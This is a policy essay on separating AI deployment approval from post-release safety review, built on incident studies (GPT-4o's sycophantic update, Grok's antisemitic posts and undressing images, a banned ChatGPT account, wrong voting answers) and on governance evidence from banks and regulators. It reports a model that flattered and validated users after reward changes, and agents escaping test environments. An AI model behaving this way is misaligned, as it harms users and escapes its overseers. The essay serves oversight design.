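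A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law is about catastrophes. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with it, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The memory update would fall far below that level, regardless of how many parents complained.

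New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act doesn't require reviewers to be independent of approvers either.

### Models that stay inside the company

California's law covers internal deployment. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. New York's law takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act mainly concerns models that a company places on the EU market. The Code covers such a model throughout its life, including its use inside the company, but a developer's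 obligations for a model it never offers to anyone else are less clear.

Company policies on internal use also vary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only where a model might circumvent oversight, though its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and always include any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds it is using such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

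A model that works around the clock can do a lot in thirty days. Approval and safety review are especially hard to separate when a model is used internally, because the researchers who want to use it are often the people best placed to notice that it is misbehaving. With no customers or journalists to raise problems, approvers also face very little outside pressure before release, so the case for a separate internal reviewer may be stronger then than after release.

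## How AI developers handled harms found after release

Published policies omit most details of how developers review safety after deployment, but when a release goes badly wrong, journalists, courts and sometimes the company itself reveal some of them. Five incidents since April 2025 are documented well enough to ask the same questions about each.

| Incident | What the company knew beforehand | Who noticed the harm | Time to action | Who decided | Did approvers review their own decision? |
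|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Some testers thought the model felt off | Users | Three days to a first fix, five to a full rollback | OpenAI, people unnamed | Apparently |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Unclear | Users | 16 hours | Unclear | Partly: the chief executive diagnosed the fault in public |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Safety staff had warned managers | Safety staff and users | At least 16 days | xAI and X, people unnamed | Probably |
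| ChatGPT account later linked to a shooting, June 2025 | Not a release decision | Software, then investigators | OpenAI banned the account that month but didn't tell the police | Disputed | Not a release decision |
| Wrong answers about voting, October 2026 | Unclear | Outside testers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The update that flattered users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

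The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small number of users generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that people in the trial preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version felt off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy,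 although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's guidelines for its models had a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. The clarity of the warning matters because an approver can dismiss a vague feeling more easily than a named fault.

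OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because users' ratings had helped to train the model and were also one of the trial's measures. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. A reviewer who had decided to withdraw the update on Friday evening would have saved roughly two days.

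OpenAI hasn't named the people who decided to launch or withdraw the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had overseen it, and neither account mentions a separate reviewer. So the approvers apparently reviewed their own decision and reversed it over a weekend. The investment experiments had also suggested that people respond to failure, and this failure was hard to miss because customers were mocking the product in public. OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore.

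The late-March version that OpenAI had just restored was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had this problem. Going back further would have undone some of ChatGPT's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had withdrawn the conspicuously flattering update in five days, but it took more than three months to replace the milder version with GPT-5, released in August. GPT-5 was less likely to validate users.

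Signs of the milder fault had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. We can't tell how many of these crises would have happened with a less flattering model. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people.

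Separating deployment approval from safety review probably wouldn't have made the April rollback much faster. The main faults were a missing test and approvers who trusted the trial users over their own experts. A separate reviewer might have helped more in the following months. A team undoing a bad release naturally compares it with the previous one, and someone with no stake in the March version would have been freer to ask whether that version was also unsafe.

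She would still have needed data that nobody was collecting, and support against commercial pressure. In October, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, a target that gives a manager a reason to think flattery is harmless.

### Sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced on 4 July 2025 that the company's chatbot, Grok, had improved significantly, according to Maginative. Four days later Grok was posting antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live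 for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies on X.

Users seem to have noticed the problems first. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account that credited X's millions of users with helping xAI identify problems quickly. It isn't clear who ordered the pause, or whether anyone at xAI treated the code change as a release that needed approval.

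On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that the underlying model had taken in too much "garbage". These explanations and the company's could all be partly true, but they call for different remedies, and training a better model takes much longer than deleting old instructions.

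The man who had announced the improvement was therefore also diagnosing the failure. An independent investigator could have helped establish which explanation was right, and so whether the problem was likely to return, but couldn't have done much about the first 16 hours. Posts this blatant would probably have shown up in a few test conversations before the change, or triggered a simple automatic alert after it.

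### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Many users asked it to undress real people. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. That is more than 11,000 an hour. By the same estimate, about 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another researcher's count of about 6,700 an hour over a single day. The two counts cover different periods and may define the images differently.

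Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Users had complained too, and one post in June 2025 about Grok altering photos of women got more than 27 million views. Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and CNN reports that it lost several staff in the weeks before the surge. One source told CNN that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok.

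X first limited image editing to paying users and later stopped users worldwide from altering images to show real people in revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) dates the restrictions on all Grok users to late on 14 January, 16 days after the start of the nonprofit's count. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors from Grok, and that the company immediately fixed any bug that let users trick Grok.

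xAI had needed only 16 hours in July. The July posts came from a bug, which is easier to deal with than a feature that many people are using roughly as the company intended. But the posts had also brought xAI little except embarrassment, while average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December. Commercial pressure could explain the delay, and so could the difficulty of deciding which edits to forbid.

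X's safety teams were already separate from Grok's developers. They were independent enough to criticise the product, but according to two people, the separation also made it hard for them to find out which xAI team to contact. Separating them further would have made this worse. They needed the power to switch off image editing and a named person at xAI who had to answer them. Even that might not have been enough, because Musk controlled both companies and could have switched the feature back on.

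The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, the network that spread the images, on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own. Ofcom's investigation partly concerns approval, since it is asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026)). The investigation doesn't cover xAI, which built the tool, because the law limits Ofcom's power to look into images made by standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026)).

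Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the case was still open in October. By then Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects hadn't consented.

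### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for catching banned users who came back.

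Monitoring therefore worked the first time but not the second. The dispute is mostly about how OpenAI responded to the first signal, and reports differ on who decided the response. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the same report but attributes the decision to management.

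Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had been involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

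The investigators were judging a user rather than a release. OpenAI could have called the police without anyone who approved the model having to admit a mistake, so separating approval from review wouldn't have solved this problem. The right fix depends on which version of events is true. The investigators needed more authority if someone overruled them. If they instead applied the company's threshold for calling the police correctly and the user's account didn't meet it, the threshold was too high.

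O'Leary's letter gives some support to the second explanation. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a time to the chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the new criteria.

A lower threshold means more false alarms. Suppose that failing to prevent an attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to someone harmless, and that a report would prevent a planned attack half the time. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the user is planning an attack is above about 1 in 500, even though 499 of every 500 reports at that threshold would concern harmless people. These numbers are invented, and frequent reports might stop people from confiding violent thoughts they would never act on. But a company that waits until an attack looks imminent is giving a lot of weight to false alarms.

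Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from AI examine AI companies' safety systems. He wants regulators with independent authority. His point also applies to a reviewing unit inside the company, since its members depend on the company's revenue too.

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. If the replies were harmful, the flagged conversations were evidence about the model as well as the user, and banning one account did not change the model for other users.

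It isn't clear whether the investigators passed the conversations to anyone responsible for the model. A separate reviewing unit could have helped, because people looking for dangerous users have no particular reason to reopen a release decision. Outsiders may soon be able to assess the replies, because the judge ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, over OpenAI's objections. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

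### Wrong answers about voting

An outside nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, found the next problem when it tested seven chatbots on questions about voting logistics before the 2026 US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the results in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

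Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the model. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website, so inactive safeguards may not explain much of what it found. But if Anthropic is right, people who use Claude through another company's app may lack protections that Anthropic's approvers had counted on. Release conditions should state which safeguards each version has, and reviewers should test each version separately.

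It seems more likely that the companies hadn't tested their chatbots' answers about voting enough than that approvers were protecting an earlier decision, and there is no sign of the latter. Voting rules change, so an answer that is correct in spring can be wrong by October even if the model stays the same. A separate unit would help only if its job included checking the answers before the election. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers, but this would not help anyone who had already missed a deadline.

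### Inquiries into escaped agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

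The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

These investigators may be able to find out who approved the tests, who saw the first signs of trouble and who could have stopped the agents. Until they do, it is hard to judge whether separating approval from safety review would have helped. In the Hugging Face case, a separate reviewer would have had nothing to review without the power to make OpenAI monitor the model.

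### How publicity distorts the record

Harms that last longer are more likely to become public. Suppose developers fix 90 of every 100 harms within a day, and each of those has a 1% chance of reaching the press. The other ten continue for weeks, and each has a 50% chance. About six of the 100 would become public, and five of those would have lasted for weeks. Someone who saw only the public cases would wrongly conclude that developers usually react slowly.

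The record can also make developers look better than they are. The April update annoyed people immediately, so it became widely known. The milder flattery of the March version received much less attention until reporters interviewed dozens of employees. If a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier over a year, there may never be a leaked message or a lawsuit to reveal it.

Hindsight is especially likely to distort judgments of the Tumbler Ridge account, because the public knows about it because of what its owner did eight months later. We don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI's investigators saw that month, how many of their owners never hurt anyone, or whether earlier reports to the police had prevented an attack. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the investigators made an unusually bad decision or a typical one that had a terrible outcome.

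Companies also differ in how much they reveal. OpenAI published the dates it released and withdrew the April update and admitted that it had overridden its testers, which makes its mistakes easier to study than xAI's. ChatGPT also has far more users than most chatbots, and most of the lawsuits Bond counted over harm to chatbot users involve it. OpenAI's prominence in the record is therefore weak evidence that it reviews its releases worse than other developers do. A fairer comparison would need each company's internal list of harms, including those it fixed before anyone outside noticed.

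## Choosing a structure for an AI developer

The imagined company has to decide who will review the eleven wrong doses. It could assign someone on the head of product's team or a colleague who had no part in this launch. It could also create a permanent review unit, either under the same executive as the head of product or under a chief risk officer or board committee. Or it could hire an outside body.

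| Structure | Who decides after release | What it costs | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team does both jobs | The approver | Almost nothing extra | Delay while a newcomer learns the system | The approver excuses or hides harm from her own release |
| Fresh reviewer for each case | A colleague who took no part in that approval | A few days of briefing per case | An approver judging her own release | Colleagues go easy on each other because they will swap places |
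| Reviewing unit under the same executive | The head of the unit, unless the executive overrules her | Permanent staff | Launch work crowding out reviews | An executive who wants the launch leans on both units |
| Reviewing unit under a chief risk officer or board committee | The head of the unit or the chief risk officer | Permanent staff, a senior salary and directors' time | A product executive burying a finding | Reviewers lose touch with the product, and directors can't tell whether they are right |
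| Outside body | The outside body, if its contract gives it that power | Fees, slow starts and a security risk | A whole company looking away | A reviewer who wants the company's next contract |

### Fresh reviewers

Bringing in a colleague for each case is the easiest way to stop approvers from judging their own releases. Some evidence that a new reviewer helps comes from FDA inspections of medical device factories. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) describes a study in which George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah examined 4,767 inspections over seven years. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), that an inspector's findings were highly predictive of later recalls on a first visit, but much less so on repeat visits. After the same investigator's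 third audit of a firm, the risk of a recall rose by 57%, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. The researchers estimated that rotating inspectors would cut recalls by about 20%.

That estimate is a projection from past inspections. The inspectors were outsiders who had become familiar with a factory, and none of them were reviewing their own approvals. The study is therefore a reason to change reviewers periodically under any structure, including a separate unit.

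A fresh reviewer from the same team may also have a reason to be lenient. If everyone takes turns approving launches, the colleague who reviews the memory update in March knows that the head of product may review a launch she approved in May.

### Reporting to the product executive or to the board

A permanent unit protects reviewers' time, because nobody can move them onto a late launch. If the unit reports to the same executive as the head of product, that executive can settle disagreements quickly, but probably has launch targets too.

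Banks provide some evidence about moving the reporting line higher. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied how American banks performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board lost less of their share value than other banks, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive lost more. However, only seven of the 85 banks had the first arrangement and six had the second, and the study measured shareholders' losses, which can differ greatly from the harm a company does to other people. Having a risk committee, or a chief risk officer among the top executives, made no significant difference to share returns.

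The chief risk officer's standing may also matter. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 74 large American bank holding companies. The score reflected whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its losses on the stock market's worst days fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. This link may exist only because cautious banks both pay risk officers well and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and using its earlier history. Because the score combines several measures, it can't show which of them helped.

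Directors also have to understand what the reviewers tell them. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) argue that a board's competence determines a bank's long-term risk, and cite the downfall of Credit Suisse as a lesson. But Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more financially experienced directors did no better in the crisis, and in some calculations did worse. An AI developer's board probably needs someone who can follow a technical argument and whose reputation doesn't depend on fast launches.

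### Hiring outsiders

An outside body is independent only if the company doesn't control its income. The best evidence for this comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even though the true figures were typically higher.

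The researchers put 233 of 473 factories under a new auditing system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had experts recheck a fifth of their visits. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, they couldn't tell which change mattered most. Pollution readings also have a right answer that an expert can check, unlike a judgement about whether a chatbot makes people dependent.

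AI developers mostly choose and pay their own outside reviewers, as factories in Gujarat once did with their pollution auditors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading developers, companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Several developers could instead pay into a common fund whose managers assign the reviewers. But even well-paid outside reviewers would be slow to act on a complaint that arrives at midnight, so they seem better suited to checking a company's reviews than to making its urgent decisions.

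### The three lines model

Many large companies organise risk work using the three lines model, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could do the same. The first line is the people who build and release products, such as research leads and product managers, and they are responsible for the risks. The second line, usually a risk team and a legal and compliance team, helps them manage those risks and questions how they do it. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

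The reviewing unit belongs in the second line, which also advises on releases. Adopting the three lines model therefore doesn't by itself separate advising on releases from reviewing them afterwards, and neither does following the EU's code. The company also has to give the two jobs to different people in the second line.

Schuett advises large technology companies to expand their existing risk teams rather than create a new one for AI, because a new team could blur who is responsible. He also cites the criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A reviewing unit should therefore have one named head who is responsible for every open file.

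In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Critics also complain that staff in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

### What internal audit does

Schuett's later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), looks more closely at the third line. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on how large the risks are. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't report to those executives.

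Schuett accepts that internal audit has limits. Auditors who find a flaw in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Internal audit also depends on able people, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. He thinks companies should plan for these problems rather than do without internal auditors, and he recommends using outside auditors as well.

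Internal audit can't replace the reviewing unit. A reviewer decides whether to switch off the memory feature, and an auditor later checks whether the reviewer received the file promptly and could read the logs, and whether the developer carried out her order. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, and in six weeks the assistant would give 8,400 more wrong doses.

### How to set up the audit

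Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare the practical options in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They reason from auditing standards and other industries because there was little experience at AI developers to draw on.

A company first has to decide what to audit. Checking the model itself gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it requires scarce specialists and the findings soon go out of date. Checking who has authority over decisions is cheaper and the findings stay relevant for longer, but it can give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written incident policies and a risk register, yet it left known weaknesses unpatched. The most useful audit of a reviewing unit would probably cover the systems around the model. For example, an auditor could send a test complaint through monitoring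 and see whether anyone could switch the feature off.

The company also has to choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and can keep sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly, but it needs access to that material and may want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also suggest a cooling-off period for auditors who used to work on safety, so that nobody audits controls they recently helped design.

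High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues reserve them for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether the company is keeping its logs.

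The information auditors need depends on the question. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, so auditors also need interviews and incident records to learn what people do. Model weights and detailed logs are the most sensitive information. A company can reduce the risk of sharing them by using monitored sessions and secure rooms, as OpenAI did in part when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the private reasoning of two models.

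### Powers and access

The reviewing unit should be able to restrict or roll back a release without the approvers' consent. The months of argument over Bextra support this, but they concern only one drug. Another part of the Gujarat trial provides stronger evidence. Officials increased inspections of some factories from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution. In their preliminary analysis, they suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Finding more problems may achieve little if the people who find them can't do much about them.

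The head of product should also keep the power to withdraw her own update, so that she can switch off the memory feature immediately without waiting for a reviewer. But she shouldn't be able to close the safety review on her own and leave the feature running, or restore a feature that the reviewers have restricted. This lets the company act quickly when she is candid about a problem, with the reviewers as a safeguard if she isn't. None of the cases from banks or regulators tests this rule directly.

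The company also has to build a way to turn off what it has deployed. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents, recommends that developers be able to remove single features or whole models quickly, and that they limit the harm the removal causes. If nobody can turn memory off separately, a reviewer who wants to act on eleven wrong doses would have to shut down the entire assistant, which she will hesitate to do.

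Reviewers should be able to read conversation logs and the approval record, run the old and new versions of the model, and require new logging without asking the approving unit. Most of this does not require holding a copy of the weights. Boeing's undisclosed simulator result and the Argentine banking model suggest that access matters. Neither case isolates the effect of access, but reviewers probably could not do their work without it.

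### Money, careers and appeals

The unit's budget should come from the board or the chief executive rather than the product division, with part of it reserved for investigations the reviewers choose. The evidence for this consists of case histories, such as the FDA safety office's lack of control over its agenda and the closure of the nuclear regulator's office for operating experience. These cases are stronger evidence of what can go wrong than of how much a protected budget would help.

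The evidence on pay is stronger, because it includes the Gujarat trial and Berg's study of risk managers on fixed salaries. Reviewers should receive fixed salaries comparable to the approvers', with no bonus for launches or withdrawals. Approvers shouldn't sit on the panels that decide reviewers' promotions. Reviewers' next jobs also matter, since a reviewer who hopes to rejoin the head of product's team in a year has a reason to please her now.

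Only the board, or its independent directors, should be able to dismiss the head of the unit. Swiss banking rules give the board this power over a bank's chief risk officer. The evidence that this arrangement improves decisions is weak, because the comparison by Aebi and colleagues covers few banks and concerns reporting lines rather than dismissal.

Both sides should be able to appeal to someone who neither approved the release nor gains from it. Any restriction should stay in force during the appeal, and anyone who overrules the reviewers should explain why in writing. The nearest precedents are the FDA's unused appeals procedure and the requirement that Europe's approval committee give reasons, but we can't tell from either whether appeals lead to better decisions.

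### Using what the approvers know

The head of product should brief the reviewer, provide figures on the feature's benefits and comment in writing on the draft finding. The reviewer has to answer her comments but can still decide against her. The overcautious players in the poker-like experiments are fairly direct evidence that reviewers may be too cautious if they don't hear the case for keeping a product, though the stakes in the experiments were small.

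The reviewer will probably learn more from an interview than from a form because, as at the Chinese banks, some of what colleagues learn from each other may be hard to write down. But the approver's comments must not become a veto, a risk that the dispute over Graham's Vioxx study illustrates. At the imagined company, the decision-maker and the head of product should receive the draft at the same time, so that nobody can quietly soften it first.

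### A developer of 60 people

Suppose a developer employs 60 people and its monitoring produces one serious file a week, which takes three days to investigate. A reviewer has about four working days a week after meetings and leave. One full-time reviewer could handle these files and have about one day a week left for questions of her own.

Two colleagues from different teams could each spend half a day a week as deputies, taking cases when she is away or would otherwise have to judge her own earlier decision. With a support agent spending half his time on monitoring, the arrangement uses 1.7 full-time posts, or nearly 3% of the staff.

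The chief executive probably approves releases at a company this small, so an independent director should set the reviewer's pay and hear appeals. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about five reviewers after allowing for leave, which the company can't afford. Instead, the engineers who already share night duty could have authority to switch off a feature until the reviewer arrives.

Schuett suggests that a medium-sized research lab without internal auditors make at least one person responsible for internal audit. A company of 60 might do better to buy a few weeks of auditing a year from an outside firm that reports to the independent director. It can bring the work in-house later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, according to Gomez and colleagues.

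### A developer of 4,000 people

A company of 4,000 might produce 30 serious files a week. If each file takes three days, the unit has 90 days of work a week, enough for 22 to 23 reviewers working four days a week. If reviewers also keep a quarter of their time for their own investigations, the unit needs 30. Five more people could keep one reviewer on duty at all hours, three could be specialists in subjects such as medicine and child development, and two could run the unit. That makes 40 people, or 1% of the staff.

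The number of hours the unit has free from launch work matters more than its size relative to the approving unit, as the FDA's staffing figures showed. None of the 40 people should therefore have duties with launch deadlines.

At this size, the company can have a chief risk officer whose team advises on releases. The head of the reviewing unit should report to the board's risk committee, because otherwise the chief risk officer would be judging releases she had recommended. Reviewers can specialise in a product but should change products every couple of years, with the changes staggered so that somebody always knows each product's history. A handful of internal auditors would check both teams.

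A committee's title doesn't always show whether a company has separated deployment approval from later safety review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that has one governance board oversee all its most advanced models. The board's members come from responsible AI, technology risk and legal roles, so they are fairly separate from product development. But they review both risk assessments and decisions about escalating problems, so the same people could approve a model's safeguards and later judge whether those safeguards had failed.

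### Models used only inside the company

When researchers use a new model internally, there may be no release date to mark the start of post-deployment review, so the company has to choose a starting point, such as the first time anyone outside the training team uses the model. The company should also approve each new permission separately. Letting the model read the company's code, letting it change that code and letting it run experiments overnight carry different risks, so approval for the first shouldn't cover the others.

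*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use of a model produces none of the outside signals that often prompt companies to fix public products. Internal models may also have fewer restrictions and more access to sensitive systems. Gomez and colleagues add that current outside checks mostly don't cover internal use. The reviewing unit therefore can't wait for complaints. It needs its own logs and tests, and a way for researchers to report odd behaviour without going through their manager.

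*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose information about an internal model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. Approvers could use the same headings in the record they hand to reviewers. A month later, a reviewer could compare that record with what the model is doing.

The reviewers should be people whose own work doesn't depend on the model. This is hard to arrange if the whole company uses the model, but a reviewer who isn't running an experiment with it loses less by stopping it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a suggestion that developers borrow oversight methods from work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear reactors, which, like AI models, can cause harm before anyone sells a product.

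### When one team should do both jobs

Keeping the jobs together saves time, and a short calculation can show when that matters most. Suppose the head of product acts immediately on some harms but leaves the others until the next update replaces this one, 42 days later. A separate reviewer always acts correctly but needs four days to learn the system. The combined team does less harm only if the head of product acts on more than

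1 − 4/42 ≈ 90%

of the real harms. If a new update removes the fault every seven days, she needs to act on only 43%. If the reviewer already knows the system and needs one day, the figure for a six-week update rises to 98%.

Under the uneven rule, the company wouldn't have to choose, because the head of product could still withdraw her own update at once. The best remaining reasons to combine the jobs are expertise, cost and clear responsibility. The company may need all its weapons experts before release, or it may have only ten employees, all of whom took part in the launch. A team that has to deal with the consequences of its own approvals may also make them more carefully.

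One team can handle both deployment approval and later safety review well if harms appear quickly, people outside the team can see them too, and engineers can easily undo the release. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, met those conditions, but the milder flattery in the previous version was much harder to see from outside.

A small developer could reasonably start with one team handling both approval and review, and have an independent director read a few closed files each month. It should appoint a separate reviewer once its product can cause serious harm that only the company's own logs would reveal. At that point customers can no longer expose mistakes that the approvers missed or kept quiet about.

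## Running the review and checking that it works

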